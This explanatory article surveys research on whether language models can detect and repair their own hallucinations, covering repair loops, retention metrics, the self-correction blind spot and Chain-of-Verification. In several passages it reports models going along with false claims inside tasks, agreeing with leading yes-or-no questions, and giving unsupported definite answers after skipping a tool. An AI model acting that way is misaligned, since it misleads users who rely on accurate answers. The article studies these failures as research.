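# Can a Language Model Reliably Repair Its Own Hallucinations?

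## What happens when a model repairs its own hallucinations?

A large language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and some of its fluent statements are false. Many systems deal with this by using a model twice, first to write an answer and then to rewrite or delete the statements that a check has marked as doubtful. Researchers call this self-correction, or self-repair when the same model does both the writing and the rewriting. Whether the second pass makes an answer more accurate depends a good deal on what finds the errors and what new information the model has in that pass.

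In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) define hallucinations as text that is fluent and grammatical but inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence. Its fluency gives readers no warning of the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

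Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations into two kinds. A factuality error conflicts with established knowledge about the world or has no basis in it. Their example is an answer that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness error departs from a source the model was given. In their example, a passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the "mountain ranges of central Africa". The difference matters for repair because a second reading of the passage could find the correct origin of the Nile, whereas a model that gets the telephone wrong may have nothing better to check its answer against than the memory that produced the error.

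*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count the first kind as hallucination. It reserves the word for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. By this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games of 2024. The wider definition is more useful here because a stale fact misleads a reader as surely as an invented one, so a repair system has to catch both.

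### The repair loop

Suppose a model, in the role of generator, writes this short biography of an invented scientist:

> Agnes Torvald was a Norwegian geologist. She joined the University of Bergen in 1958. She later mapped the glaciers of Svalbard and wrote a textbook.

Everything in it is true of the invented Torvald except the year, which should be 1948.

The next step is to split the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact that a checker can judge on its own. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scored biographies by atomic claim because whole sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Torvald's biography yields six claims: Torvald was Norwegian; Torvald was a geologist; Torvald joined the University of Bergen; Torvald joined it in 1958; Torvald mapped the glaciers of Svalbard;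 Torvald wrote a textbook. Each claim names Torvald instead of using a pronoun, so that it makes sense out of context.

Then a verifier, which may be a model, a simpler program or a person, checks each claim. Suppose it looks Torvald up in a biographical dictionary, where the entry gives 1948 and does not mention a textbook. The verifier therefore flags the year and the textbook. It is right to flag the year, but the textbook claim is correct, so the second flag is a false flag, raised only because the dictionary is incomplete.

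The repairer now receives the draft and the two flags. It can delete the year ("She joined the University of Bergen"), replace it with 1948, or use a vaguer phrase, such as "after the Second World War". It also has to address the textbook claim, which is true. If it changes "wrote a textbook" to "wrote an atlas", it makes that claim false. This is called repair damage, a term that also covers any new false claim the repairer adds while rewriting.

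Because of this risk, a careful system splits and checks the text again before anyone reads it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tests such a system on faithfulness errors, using 916 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents and in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. A set of fixed rules split the answers into 7,926 claims. One model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated whether the document supported each claim and flagged 3,014, and a smaller one, Qwen-2.5-7B, did the rewriting. Neither model had written the answers, so the study did not test self-repair. The smaller model proposed 1,686 rewrites, but only 913 passed a final check, which looked for numbers, dates and names absent from the document and then verified the new wording.

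One of their cases also shows how much the result depends on how claims are split. A claim about a criminal suspect combined an arrest on 26 March, which was not in the document, with a possible 15-year sentence, which was. Because the splitter had not separated the two, deleting the claim removed the true half along with the false one, while the rewriter kept "She could face 15 years in prison."

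### Which steps the same model performs

A single model can run the whole loop by splitting its own text into claims, judging them and rewriting them. Doing this without outside information is called intrinsic self-correction. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) includes a simple version as a baseline for factuality. Models such as GPT-5.2 write biographies and other long answers, and the same model is then prompted to revise the whole text by removing uncertain claims or making them less specific. For Torvald, the model would have to identify 1958 as uncertain using the same memory that produced it, and models often miss their own errors.

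In a second arrangement, the generator still does the rewriting, but the flags come from another source. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, had four models, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to GPT-5.4-mini, answer clinical questions and explain their reasoning. A separate model, gemma-4-31B-it, split each explanation into claims and flagged the bad ones. The original model then answered the question again, with the flagged statements in its prompt but without its earlier explanation. On questions about a patient's discharge notes, which test faithfulness, the model already had the notes, so a flag only identified the error. On medical exam questions, which test factuality, a flag for a contradiction also included the passage that the claim contradicted.

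A third arrangement uses external evidence like that passage, which is information the model did not have when it wrote the first answer. In *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), an early system of this kind, the model PaLM turns a draft into search queries, reads the Google Search results, judges whether each one disagrees with the draft, and edits the draft if so. One demonstration in its prompts starts from a draft which states that airflow switches between the nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The retrieved article gives two hours, and the edit changes only that figure. RARR performed self-repair when PaLM had written the draft, but Gao and colleagues also ran it on drafts by GPT-3 and LaMDA, where PaLM was correcting another model's work.

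Some systems fall between these types. In *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Omni-7B describes an image, lists the facts it can see in the image, separately lists the facts in its description, and later rewrites the description. A fixed formula determines what to rewrite. It gives each claim a risk of (1 − *s*) + λ*c*, where *s* measures how well the claim matches the facts from the image, *c* measures how strongly it conflicts with them, and λ sets how much conflict counts. The flags come from outside the model, but the model produces both lists that the formula compares.

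### How to tell whether a repair worked

The obvious measure is the share of claims that are false. Torvald's biography starts at one in six, or 17%, and a good repair brings this to zero. Unfortunately a very bad repair does the same:

| What the second pass does | False claims among those left | Original claims kept or replaced | Correct claims made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 6 (17%) | 6 of 6 | 0 |
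| Corrects the year, leaves the rest | 0 of 6 (0%) | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Deletes both flagged claims | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Corrects the year, turns the textbook into an atlas | 1 of 6 (17%) | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Deletes all but "Torvald was a geologist" | 0 of 1 (0%) | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| Deletes everything | 0 of 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

If repairs are judged only by how many false claims remain, a biography cut to one accurate word of description scores as well as a perfect repair, and so does a blank page. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about models in general, noting that a model that always replies "I don't know" never errs. The share of claims that are false is undefined for a blank page, because it contains no claims, so each study has to pick a convention. Jang and colleagues leave answers without claims out of their averages. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods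 Make LLMs More Factual?*, give them a precision of zero, which counts them as failures. The choice can change the results when a repair method deletes freely.

Repairs therefore also need to be measured by retention, the share of the original answer that survives. Mulakkayala and colleagues found a trade-off between removing unsupported content and retaining the answer. Llama-3.1-70B, one of their judge models, found unsupported content in 91.4% of the untouched answers. Deleting every flagged claim cut this to 65.3% and kept 64.3% of the text. Rewriting flagged claims, with deletion as a last resort, cut it only to 70.5% but kept 80.1% of the text. The order of the methods deserves more trust than the percentages, because two other judge models ranked them the same way but gave widely different percentages. Gemma-2-27B, for example, found unsupported content in more than 94% of the answers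 whatever the method.

Gao and colleagues measure retention by counting edits. They divide the number of single-character changes by the length of the original and subtract the result from 1, with a floor of zero. The score is also zero if human readers judge that the revision has lost the original intent. They adopted this measure because an editor could otherwise get a perfect score for support by replacing the whole text with any retrieved document, which supports itself. But retention is a poor measure of quality. In one restaurant description, the system of Mulakkayala and colleagues replaced a claim about the ambiance with a sentence about the menu, and the claim still counted as retained.

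F1@K is a common way to combine accuracy and coverage in one number. If an answer makes *T* claims and evidence supports *S* of them, its precision is *S*/*T*. Its recall is *S*/*K*, capped at 1, where *K* is the number of supported facts that a full answer should contain. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets it to zero when no supported claim remains. With *K* = 6, Torvald's untouched biography scores 0.83 and the corrected one scores 1. The version that loses both flagged claims scores 0.80, slightly worse than no repair, because one of those claims was true. The version with only one surviving claim scores 0.29.

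True but irrelevant claims can also inflate such scores. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five methods meant to make its first answers more factual, and found many of these claims in the results. When they filtered them out, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

The third measure is the number of correct claims that the repair makes false. In the atlas version of Torvald's life, the repairer corrected one false claim and made a correct one false, so there was one false claim both before and after, and that count alone would show no change. For whole answers, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates the two effects into the probability that a right answer stays right and the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. It reports that prompting a model to raise one tends to lower the other.

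### What counts as a fair comparison

Even with good measures, gains that appear to come from self-repair can have another source. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They divide self-correction into three stages (a first response, feedback on it and a refinement) and check what information was available at each stage in each study.

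Some studies used the answer key to identify wrong answers for the repairer. RCI, a prompting method tested with GPT-3.5-Turbo on commonsense questions and computer tasks, consulted the key and left an answer alone if it was already right. Reflexion, in a test with GPT-4 on questions from the HotpotQA collection, based its feedback on whether the answer matched the key. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and a second pass would correct 8 wrong answers and spoil 8 right ones. This pass gains nothing overall, but it appears to gain 8 points if the answer key shields the right answers from revision. Kamoi and colleagues call such designs unrealistic because someone who has the answer key doesn't need the model. The exam questions in Jang and colleagues' experiment come close to this design, because the judge that flagged the claims could read a human-written explanation of the correct answer.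 The results on these questions show what a model does with very good flags, but a deployed system would seldom have them.

Kamoi and colleagues call other studies unfair because they gave the repairer a tool that the first attempt lacked. In RARR, their example, PaLM wrote its drafts from memory and could search the web only when revising. The revised text may well be better, but the improvement might come entirely from the search, and a model that had searched before writing might have done as well in one pass. A fair test starts from what they call the best possible initial response, written with every resource that the repairer will have. CRITIC, another correction method, met this standard on HotpotQA by allowing web search at both stages. For code, it is fair to keep test results for the second pass, because a program has to exist before anyone can run it.

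A careless first prompt has the same effect as a missing tool. Self-Refine, a well-known method for repeated self-correction, used wrong or poorly matched examples in the prompts for some first drafts but not in the prompts for revision. Every repair also requires extra calls to the model, so anyone who claims that repair beats other methods should compare it with one that uses about as much computing, such as a majority vote over several fresh answers.

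By these rules, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They found that correction did work with reliable outside feedback, and when models had been trained for it on large datasets. The survey mainly covers work up to May 2024, on models no newer than GPT-4 and often on mathematics or code, so its conclusions about what models can do are more dated than its rules for testing them. Kamoi and colleagues also make an exception for tasks such as naming politicians born in New York, where checking one name at a time is easier than getting the whole list right at the first attempt. A biography that can be split into atomic claims is somewhat similar, though a model checking a date from memory still has to remember the date.

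## Can a model find its own false claims unaided?

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether intrinsic self-correction works, meaning that a model corrects its own answer without a search engine, source document or second model. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics and logic, so how well it applies to hallucinations depends on why models miss their own errors.

### The first dispute

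Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had one model play generator, verifier and repairer. It answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in front of it, for up to two rounds. They tested four models on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Two of the four also answered 100 HotpotQA questions from memory, which is the closest the study came to testing factuality errors. Accuracy usually fell:

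| Model | Task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Mathematics | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | Mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

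GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on common sense questions rose to 89.7% when researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising right answers. Without the key, the model could not tell which answers needed changing, and its score collapsed. In mathematics, it kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it did change one, it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues suggest that a good first prompt already gets the model's best answer. Asking it to review that answer adds no information about the question but can still lead it to a different one.

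In another experiment, three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo criticised one another's solutions to mathematics problems. After two rounds, which took nine responses, the copies got 83.0% of the problems right, while a majority vote over nine separate responses got 88.2%.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the prompts and settings for these losses. In one example, a model correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is likely to be in a field. The model switches to "tropical forest" when told to find problems with its answer and improve it, but keeps "field" when asked only to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one.

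Their other concern was temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Suppose a model approves its own answer with probability α at temperature 1. At temperature *T*, the probability becomes α^(1/*T*) / (α^(1/*T*) + (1 − α)^(1/*T*)). If α is 0.6, the model approves the answer 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature nears zero. A low temperature therefore reduces random variation in the model's verdicts, but a model that is more likely than not to approve a wrong answer will then approve it almost every time.

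Liu and colleagues found only tiny gains. With neutral prompts and zero temperature, GPT-3.5 scored 75.92% on the 1,221 common-sense questions before review. Its score rose to 76.00%, or one more right answer, when it gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49%, or seven more, when it gave its reasons first. When the first prompt did not ask for reasoning, the better of the two review methods raised the score from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score the model got without review when the first prompt did ask for reasoning.

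Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, and one of their prompts simply asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct. After two rounds of this, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy had fallen by half a point on each task, or one question in 200, and Llama-2's had fallen by about 20 points. The neutral wording made the review nearly harmless for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger model, but the review still didn't improve its accuracy.

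Those models are now several generations old. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on mostly newer ones, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, draws about 100 questions from each of seven collections. The results were mixed. On HotpotQA, the models averaged 80.8% with a plain prompt. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised this to 85.5%, but Reflexion without its usual tools lowered it to 69.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single pass, with no review, raised the average from 80.8% to 83.3%, about half of Self-Refine's gain.

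The largest gain came on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where Self-Refine raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting score is suspiciously low, because GPQA questions normally offer four options, and guessing would have scored about 25% if Tie and colleagues kept them. Some of the improvement may therefore only make up for a poor first prompt.

Tie and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review a mixture of right and wrong answers from several models, so this was not purely self-repair. With Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, Claude corrected 52.1% of the wrong HotpotQA answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. Right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of new errors can cancel the corrections. If a share *a* of the first answers is right, the review gains 52.1 × (1 − *a*)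 points and loses 6.7 × *a*, so it breaks even when *a* is 88.6%. Claude's own first-pass score on HotpotQA was 88.3%, so at these rates, reviewing its own answers would improve its score very little.

Extra review also did little for DeepSeek-V3. Tie and colleagues class it as a reasoning model, meaning one trained further to work through problems better, and suggest that such models already correct themselves as they write. For factual errors, the researchers recommend methods that consult outside sources. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

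### The blind spot

These experiments do not show why a review fails. A model may lack the knowledge to recognise an error, or it may have that knowledge and not apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the two by showing a model the same error in two places.

Chat software labels each message with a role, such as user or model. Tsui takes a question with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and puts the answer either in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message. In Tsui's illustration, when the model continues from there, it ends its turn without comment in the first case and corrects the answer to 2 in the second. Since the wrong answer is worded identically in both cases, the model must have had the knowledge to correct it both times.

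Tsui compares how often a model reaches the right answer when an error is in its own turn with how often it does so when the error is in the user's. The blind spot is 1 minus the ratio of the first rate to the second. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered from 1.9% of errors in its own turn and 65.2% of the same errors in a user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97%.

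Across 14 open models that were not reasoning at length, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Two commercial models had smaller ones, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn reduced the average for the 14 models by 89.3%, with no training. Their average accuracies show how much difference it made:

| Where the error appeared | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
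|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Every item in these tests contains an error, so a model that doubted everything would do well. The tests therefore cannot measure how often "Wait" would make a model doubt a right answer and abandon it. Abandoning right answers was the main source of the losses that Huang and colleagues saw.

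### What carries over to facts

The errors in Tsui's main tests were also not really the models' own. The trivial ones came from simple rules, such as adding one to the answer. GPT-4.1 wrote the errors for the school problems, and the harder problems used errors from existing model-written solutions. Most are easy to detect by redoing a calculation, but a false date in a biography involves no calculation to redo.

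A smaller test in the same paper used errors much closer to hallucinations. Tsui took factual errors that two models had actually made, 76 by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 130 by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. Qwen corrected 5.3% (about 4 errors) and Llama 10.8% (about 14). Attributing the planted errors in school mathematics to a user had let Qwen recover 89.5% of the time and Llama 65.2%.

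The subject alone does not explain this gap, since Llama corrected only 4.3% of its own mathematical errors. A model's real errors are probably harder for it to catch because many occur where its knowledge is weak. Tsui does not treat 64.5% as an estimate of how often deployed models fail to correct themselves. For real errors, Tsui claims only that these small models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of those they left standing. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have had it but failed to use it even with the new label. Tsui did not try the factual test on larger models.

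### More flags, but no more right answers

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what a new label changes. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's working and kept the tasks in which the model failed to correct it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions they also repeated the false step, word for word, as a message from the user, a result from a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. They tested nine models on arithmetic and logical deduction, in 12 combinations of model and task type with 30 tasks each.

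In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one new label made the model significantly more likely to name the false step and reject it, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, the flagging rate rose from 16.7% to 70.0% when the step was presented as a memory. Repeating the step inside the model's own working raised the rate only to 23.3%, so the label did more than draw attention to the right place. A vague warning that previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

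The extra flags did not lead to significantly better final answers. Llama-3.3-70B flagged no false steps in its own working but gave the right final answer 70.0% of the time, because it often redid the sum without mentioning the mistake. With the memory label, it flagged 86.7% of the false steps, but only 56.7% of its final answers were right. With the calculator label, it flagged 3.3% and got 86.7% of final answers right. Neither difference from 70.0% was statistically significant, though 30 tasks are too few to rule out a real effect. The results for the memory label, for example, are compatible with anything from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7.

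The difference between flags and final answers matters more in factual writing. A wrong intermediate sum does no harm if the model recalculates it without flagging it and reports the right total. A biography has no final total, so a false claim that the model does not flag stays in the text. Chen, Su and colleagues did not test factual claims. Their method also requires someone to identify the false claim before relabelling it, and whether a model can repair a claim once it has been located is a separate question.

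### Why models overlook their own errors

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Models learn to chat from example answers, and people who write or rate these examples prefer error-free answers to ones that contain a mistake and its correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "However". In five widely used collections of ordinary training examples, the typical answer contained none of these words. In two collections that reasoning models generated, the typical answer contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

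To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On school mathematics, its recovery rate for errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its recovery rate for users' errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a small part of the narrower gap between the two rates. Over 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking its work. Reasoning models, which train on many such examples, had small blind spots or none.

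Tsui also found that the internal activity of two small models differs depending on whether an error is in the user's turn or the model's. Shifting Llama's activity towards the pattern for user errors, without changing the text, raised its recovery on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the activity in that direction, so it appears to work in a different way.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. As a model writes, it updates a long list of numbers that represents its current state. A small disturbance in that state, such as an error, is multiplied by a matrix *J* at each step, and the combined effect over *T* steps is the product *F* = *J*₁*J*₂…*J*_T. Under repeated application of *F*, the disturbance fades if the spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute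 value among the eigenvalues of *F*, is below 1. Otherwise it persists. They argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and report a ρ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2% for Llama-3-8B, against 0.74 and 7.4% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

Petrova and Vejsiu's argument has serious gaps. It treats a model's own error as a disturbance inside the network and a user's error as fixed text. In Tsui's experiment both are fixed text and only the label differs, so the theory does not explain the result it starts from. The explanation of "Wait" is even weaker. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a correction word works if its strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but their proof first derives the opposite condition, that the strength must be below this value. The threshold also falls to zero at ρ = 1 and is negative beyond it, so any word would work wherever a blind spot exists. They call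 the threshold "vacuous" there, and they illustrate it with ρ = 0.95, where their theorem predicts no blind spot. The measured link between ρ and the blind spot may just reflect training, since the models with a low ρ were those trained to reason.

A third explanation is that a model registers an error but carries on because of the task. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 false claims and presented each one to eight models, first alone and then inside a routine request that gave some background, specified the output and discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims presented alone but went along with 89.6% of those same claims inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went along with 31.0% and Qwen3.5-Plus with 19.3%, the lowest of the eight. The study tried up to ten versions of the request for each claim, and the models typically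 went along after one to four tries, so these figures seem to measure how often models go along over several attempts, not the risk in a single request.

Chen, Lin and colleagues studied 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they stood alone but accepted when they appeared within a task. They measured how improbable the words of each claim were to the model, and the results were almost identical in the two settings, with a correlation of 0.96. However, attention to the claim in the model's early layers was only about 60% as high within a task as when the claim stood alone. By the middle layers, the model's activity had separated into one pattern for correcting and another for complying. Adding the correcting pattern at that stage raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%.

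The first measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can assign low probability to words that are merely unusual. The success of the added pattern is better evidence that the model had the knowledge but did not act on it. However, the false claims came from users, so the study is only indirect evidence about a model's own hallucinations. A model writing a biography to a set length and format may face similar pressure to continue, but Chen, Lin and colleagues did not test that.

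### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model can give an unsupported answer even when it has all the information it needs to doubt that answer. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave Qwen3-32B small tables that were each missing one important value. Bronder told the model that a missing value was unknown, not false, and allowed it one call to a tool that would supply the value. In 33 of 512 responses, the model skipped the call and gave a definite answer that the table did not support, which is a kind of faithfulness error.

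Bronder then continued each of those 33 conversations in three ways. The model withdrew none of its answers after a tool response with no new information, although its instructions already gave it reason to. It withdrew all 33 after a response that supplied a contradicting value and kept all 33 after one that supplied a supporting value. The tasks were artificial, and not every model failed. Gemma 4 31B used the tool every time and never made an unsupported claim.

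When a model reviews a claim from memory and approves an error, it can be hard to tell whether it failed to use the right fact or never had it. Suppose a model writes that Agnes Torvald joined the University of Bergen in 1958, then approves that date when it reviews the biography. If it gives the correct date, 1948, when asked in a new conversation, it had the fact, and a different label, a "Wait" or a separate question might be enough to bring it out during review. If it answers 1958 again, it probably has no better date, and another review from memory can only approve the error or replace it with a guess.

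## Does it help to check each claim apart from the first draft?

A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it. When it reviews its own draft, that text includes the claims it is supposed to check. If the draft says that Agnes Torvald joined the University of Bergen in 1958, the model becomes more likely to write 1958 again, whether or not the date is right. One remedy is to ask the model for the fact again without showing it the draft, then compare the two answers. This goes further than the relabelling that reduced the blind spot for a model's own errors, because a relabelled claim is still in the text for the model to copy.

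### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built the best-known method of this kind. A single model carries out four steps:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test its claims. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, the model might ask when the war started and ended.
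3. It answers those questions from memory.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

The researchers tried several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass, with the draft in the prompt. In the two-step version, the model answers the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so that one answer cannot influence another. The factor+revise version adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and states whether they agree.

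The wording of the questions matters too. An open question such as "When did Agnes Torvald join the University of Bergen?" keeps the suspect date out of the prompt, whereas the yes-or-no question "Did she join in 1958?" repeats it. On lists drawn from Wikipedia categories, the factored version reached 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a yes-or-no question whether or not the stated fact was correct.

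In the main experiments, Llama 65B played every role and had no outside information, so this was intrinsic self-correction of factuality errors:

| Version | Precision, Wikidata lists | Precision, Wikipedia category lists | Supported facts in biographies | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested | not tested |
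| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4% | 12.3 |

For biographies, the total gain was 15.5 percentage points. Checking with the draft in view accounted for 4.9 of these, hiding the draft added 2.9, and explicitly comparing the answers with the draft added 7.7. The largest gain came when the model looked at the draft again. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test the comparison without first hiding the draft, so it might have worked nearly as well without that step.

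The method also removed true claims. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the right names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. The loss was smaller for biographies. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that factor+revise reduced the unsupported facts per biography from about 7.3 to 3.5, and the supported ones only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

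Dhuliawala and colleagues explain the gains by noting that only about 17% of the names in Llama's Wikidata lists were right, while it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. But lists of names are the exception that Kamoi and colleagues allowed for, so the same gap may not appear for a single date in a biography.

The paper's example of the comparison step also flags an error where there is none. A draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and the model asks when Texas seceded from Mexico and answers 1836. The researchers expect the comparison to report an inconsistency, but both dates are correct and refer to different events.

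### Tests on later models

Chain-of-Verification has performed less well on newer models. In the benchmark by Tie and colleagues, it raised the average score on HotpotQA by 2.3 points, slightly less than step-by-step reasoning with no review. Self-Refine, which lets the model see its draft during review, raised the score about twice as much. It also scored higher than Chain-of-Verification on four of the six datasets where both methods were tested. Hiding the draft gave Chain-of-Verification no general advantage, though most of these tasks involve reasoning or mathematics, and the two methods also differ in other ways.

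The method also depends on what the model remembers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 819 summaries from a collection with planted errors, so the model was not repairing its own work. An automated judge scored the revisions 45 out of 100 for factuality when the model answered its questions from memory, 50 when it used excerpts from Google results, and 63 when it had the original article.

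Separate answers can also be hard to combine. In one case that used Bing excerpts, the revised summary stated that the chief executive of Ozy Media had been arrested on fraud charges, then added that there was no information about the arrest.

A 2026 experiment tested a weaker kind of separation, in which the reviewer still reads the draft but not the conversation that produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and planted 150 errors in them. The same model then looked for the errors, without repairing them. Song scored each review by F1, which balances the share of reported errors that were real against the share of planted errors that the model found:

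| Review | F1 | Factual errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original session | 27.1% | 50% |
| Twice, in the original session | 21.7% | 40% |
| In a new session, with the original request | 23.8% | 41% |
| In a new session, with only the finished text | 28.6% | 48% |

The new session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its small lead over a single review was not statistically significant. That lead is uncertain because Song left out one run of single reviews whose records could not be verified, and including it would have made the lead significant. The reviews were also in different languages, Korean in the original session and English in the new one. For this recent model, there is no firm evidence that a new session finds more errors than a single review.

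### Contradictions between two samples

Another approach is to have the model write the same sentence twice and look for conflicts between the two versions, as Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) do in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*. Contradictory statements cannot both be true, so a conflict shows that at least one is false, even without a reference to check against.

A small program first reduces each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object. The generator then receives the topic, the preceding sentences, the subject and the relation, and has to supply the object. In one example, ChatGPT had written that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born in the United States on 15 August 1955. When it supplied the date without seeing that sentence, it gave the year as 1960. An analyser, which can be the same model, then checks whether the two versions conflict and, if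 they do, removes the disputed detail. In this example, it left "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." The procedure goes over the text three times and then deletes any sentences still in conflict.

Deletion was right here, because Freeman was born in 1957 and both dates were wrong. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. In other cases the method discards a correct answer. ChatGPT first placed the PlayStation 4 in the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles and then, correctly, in the fourth. The repaired sentence gave only the console's release date.

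Mündler and colleagues tested the method on 360 descriptions of 30 subjects by four models. It revealed contradictions in 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences and 22.9% of those by Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. When ChatGPT both generated and analysed the text, 84.2% of its flags were right, and the revisions removed 89.5% of the contradictions. With Vicuna-13B analysing the same ChatGPT text, the system caught only 25.1% of the contradictions. A second sample helps little if the analysing model does not recognise the conflict. Detection also used 79 times as much text as writing the description.

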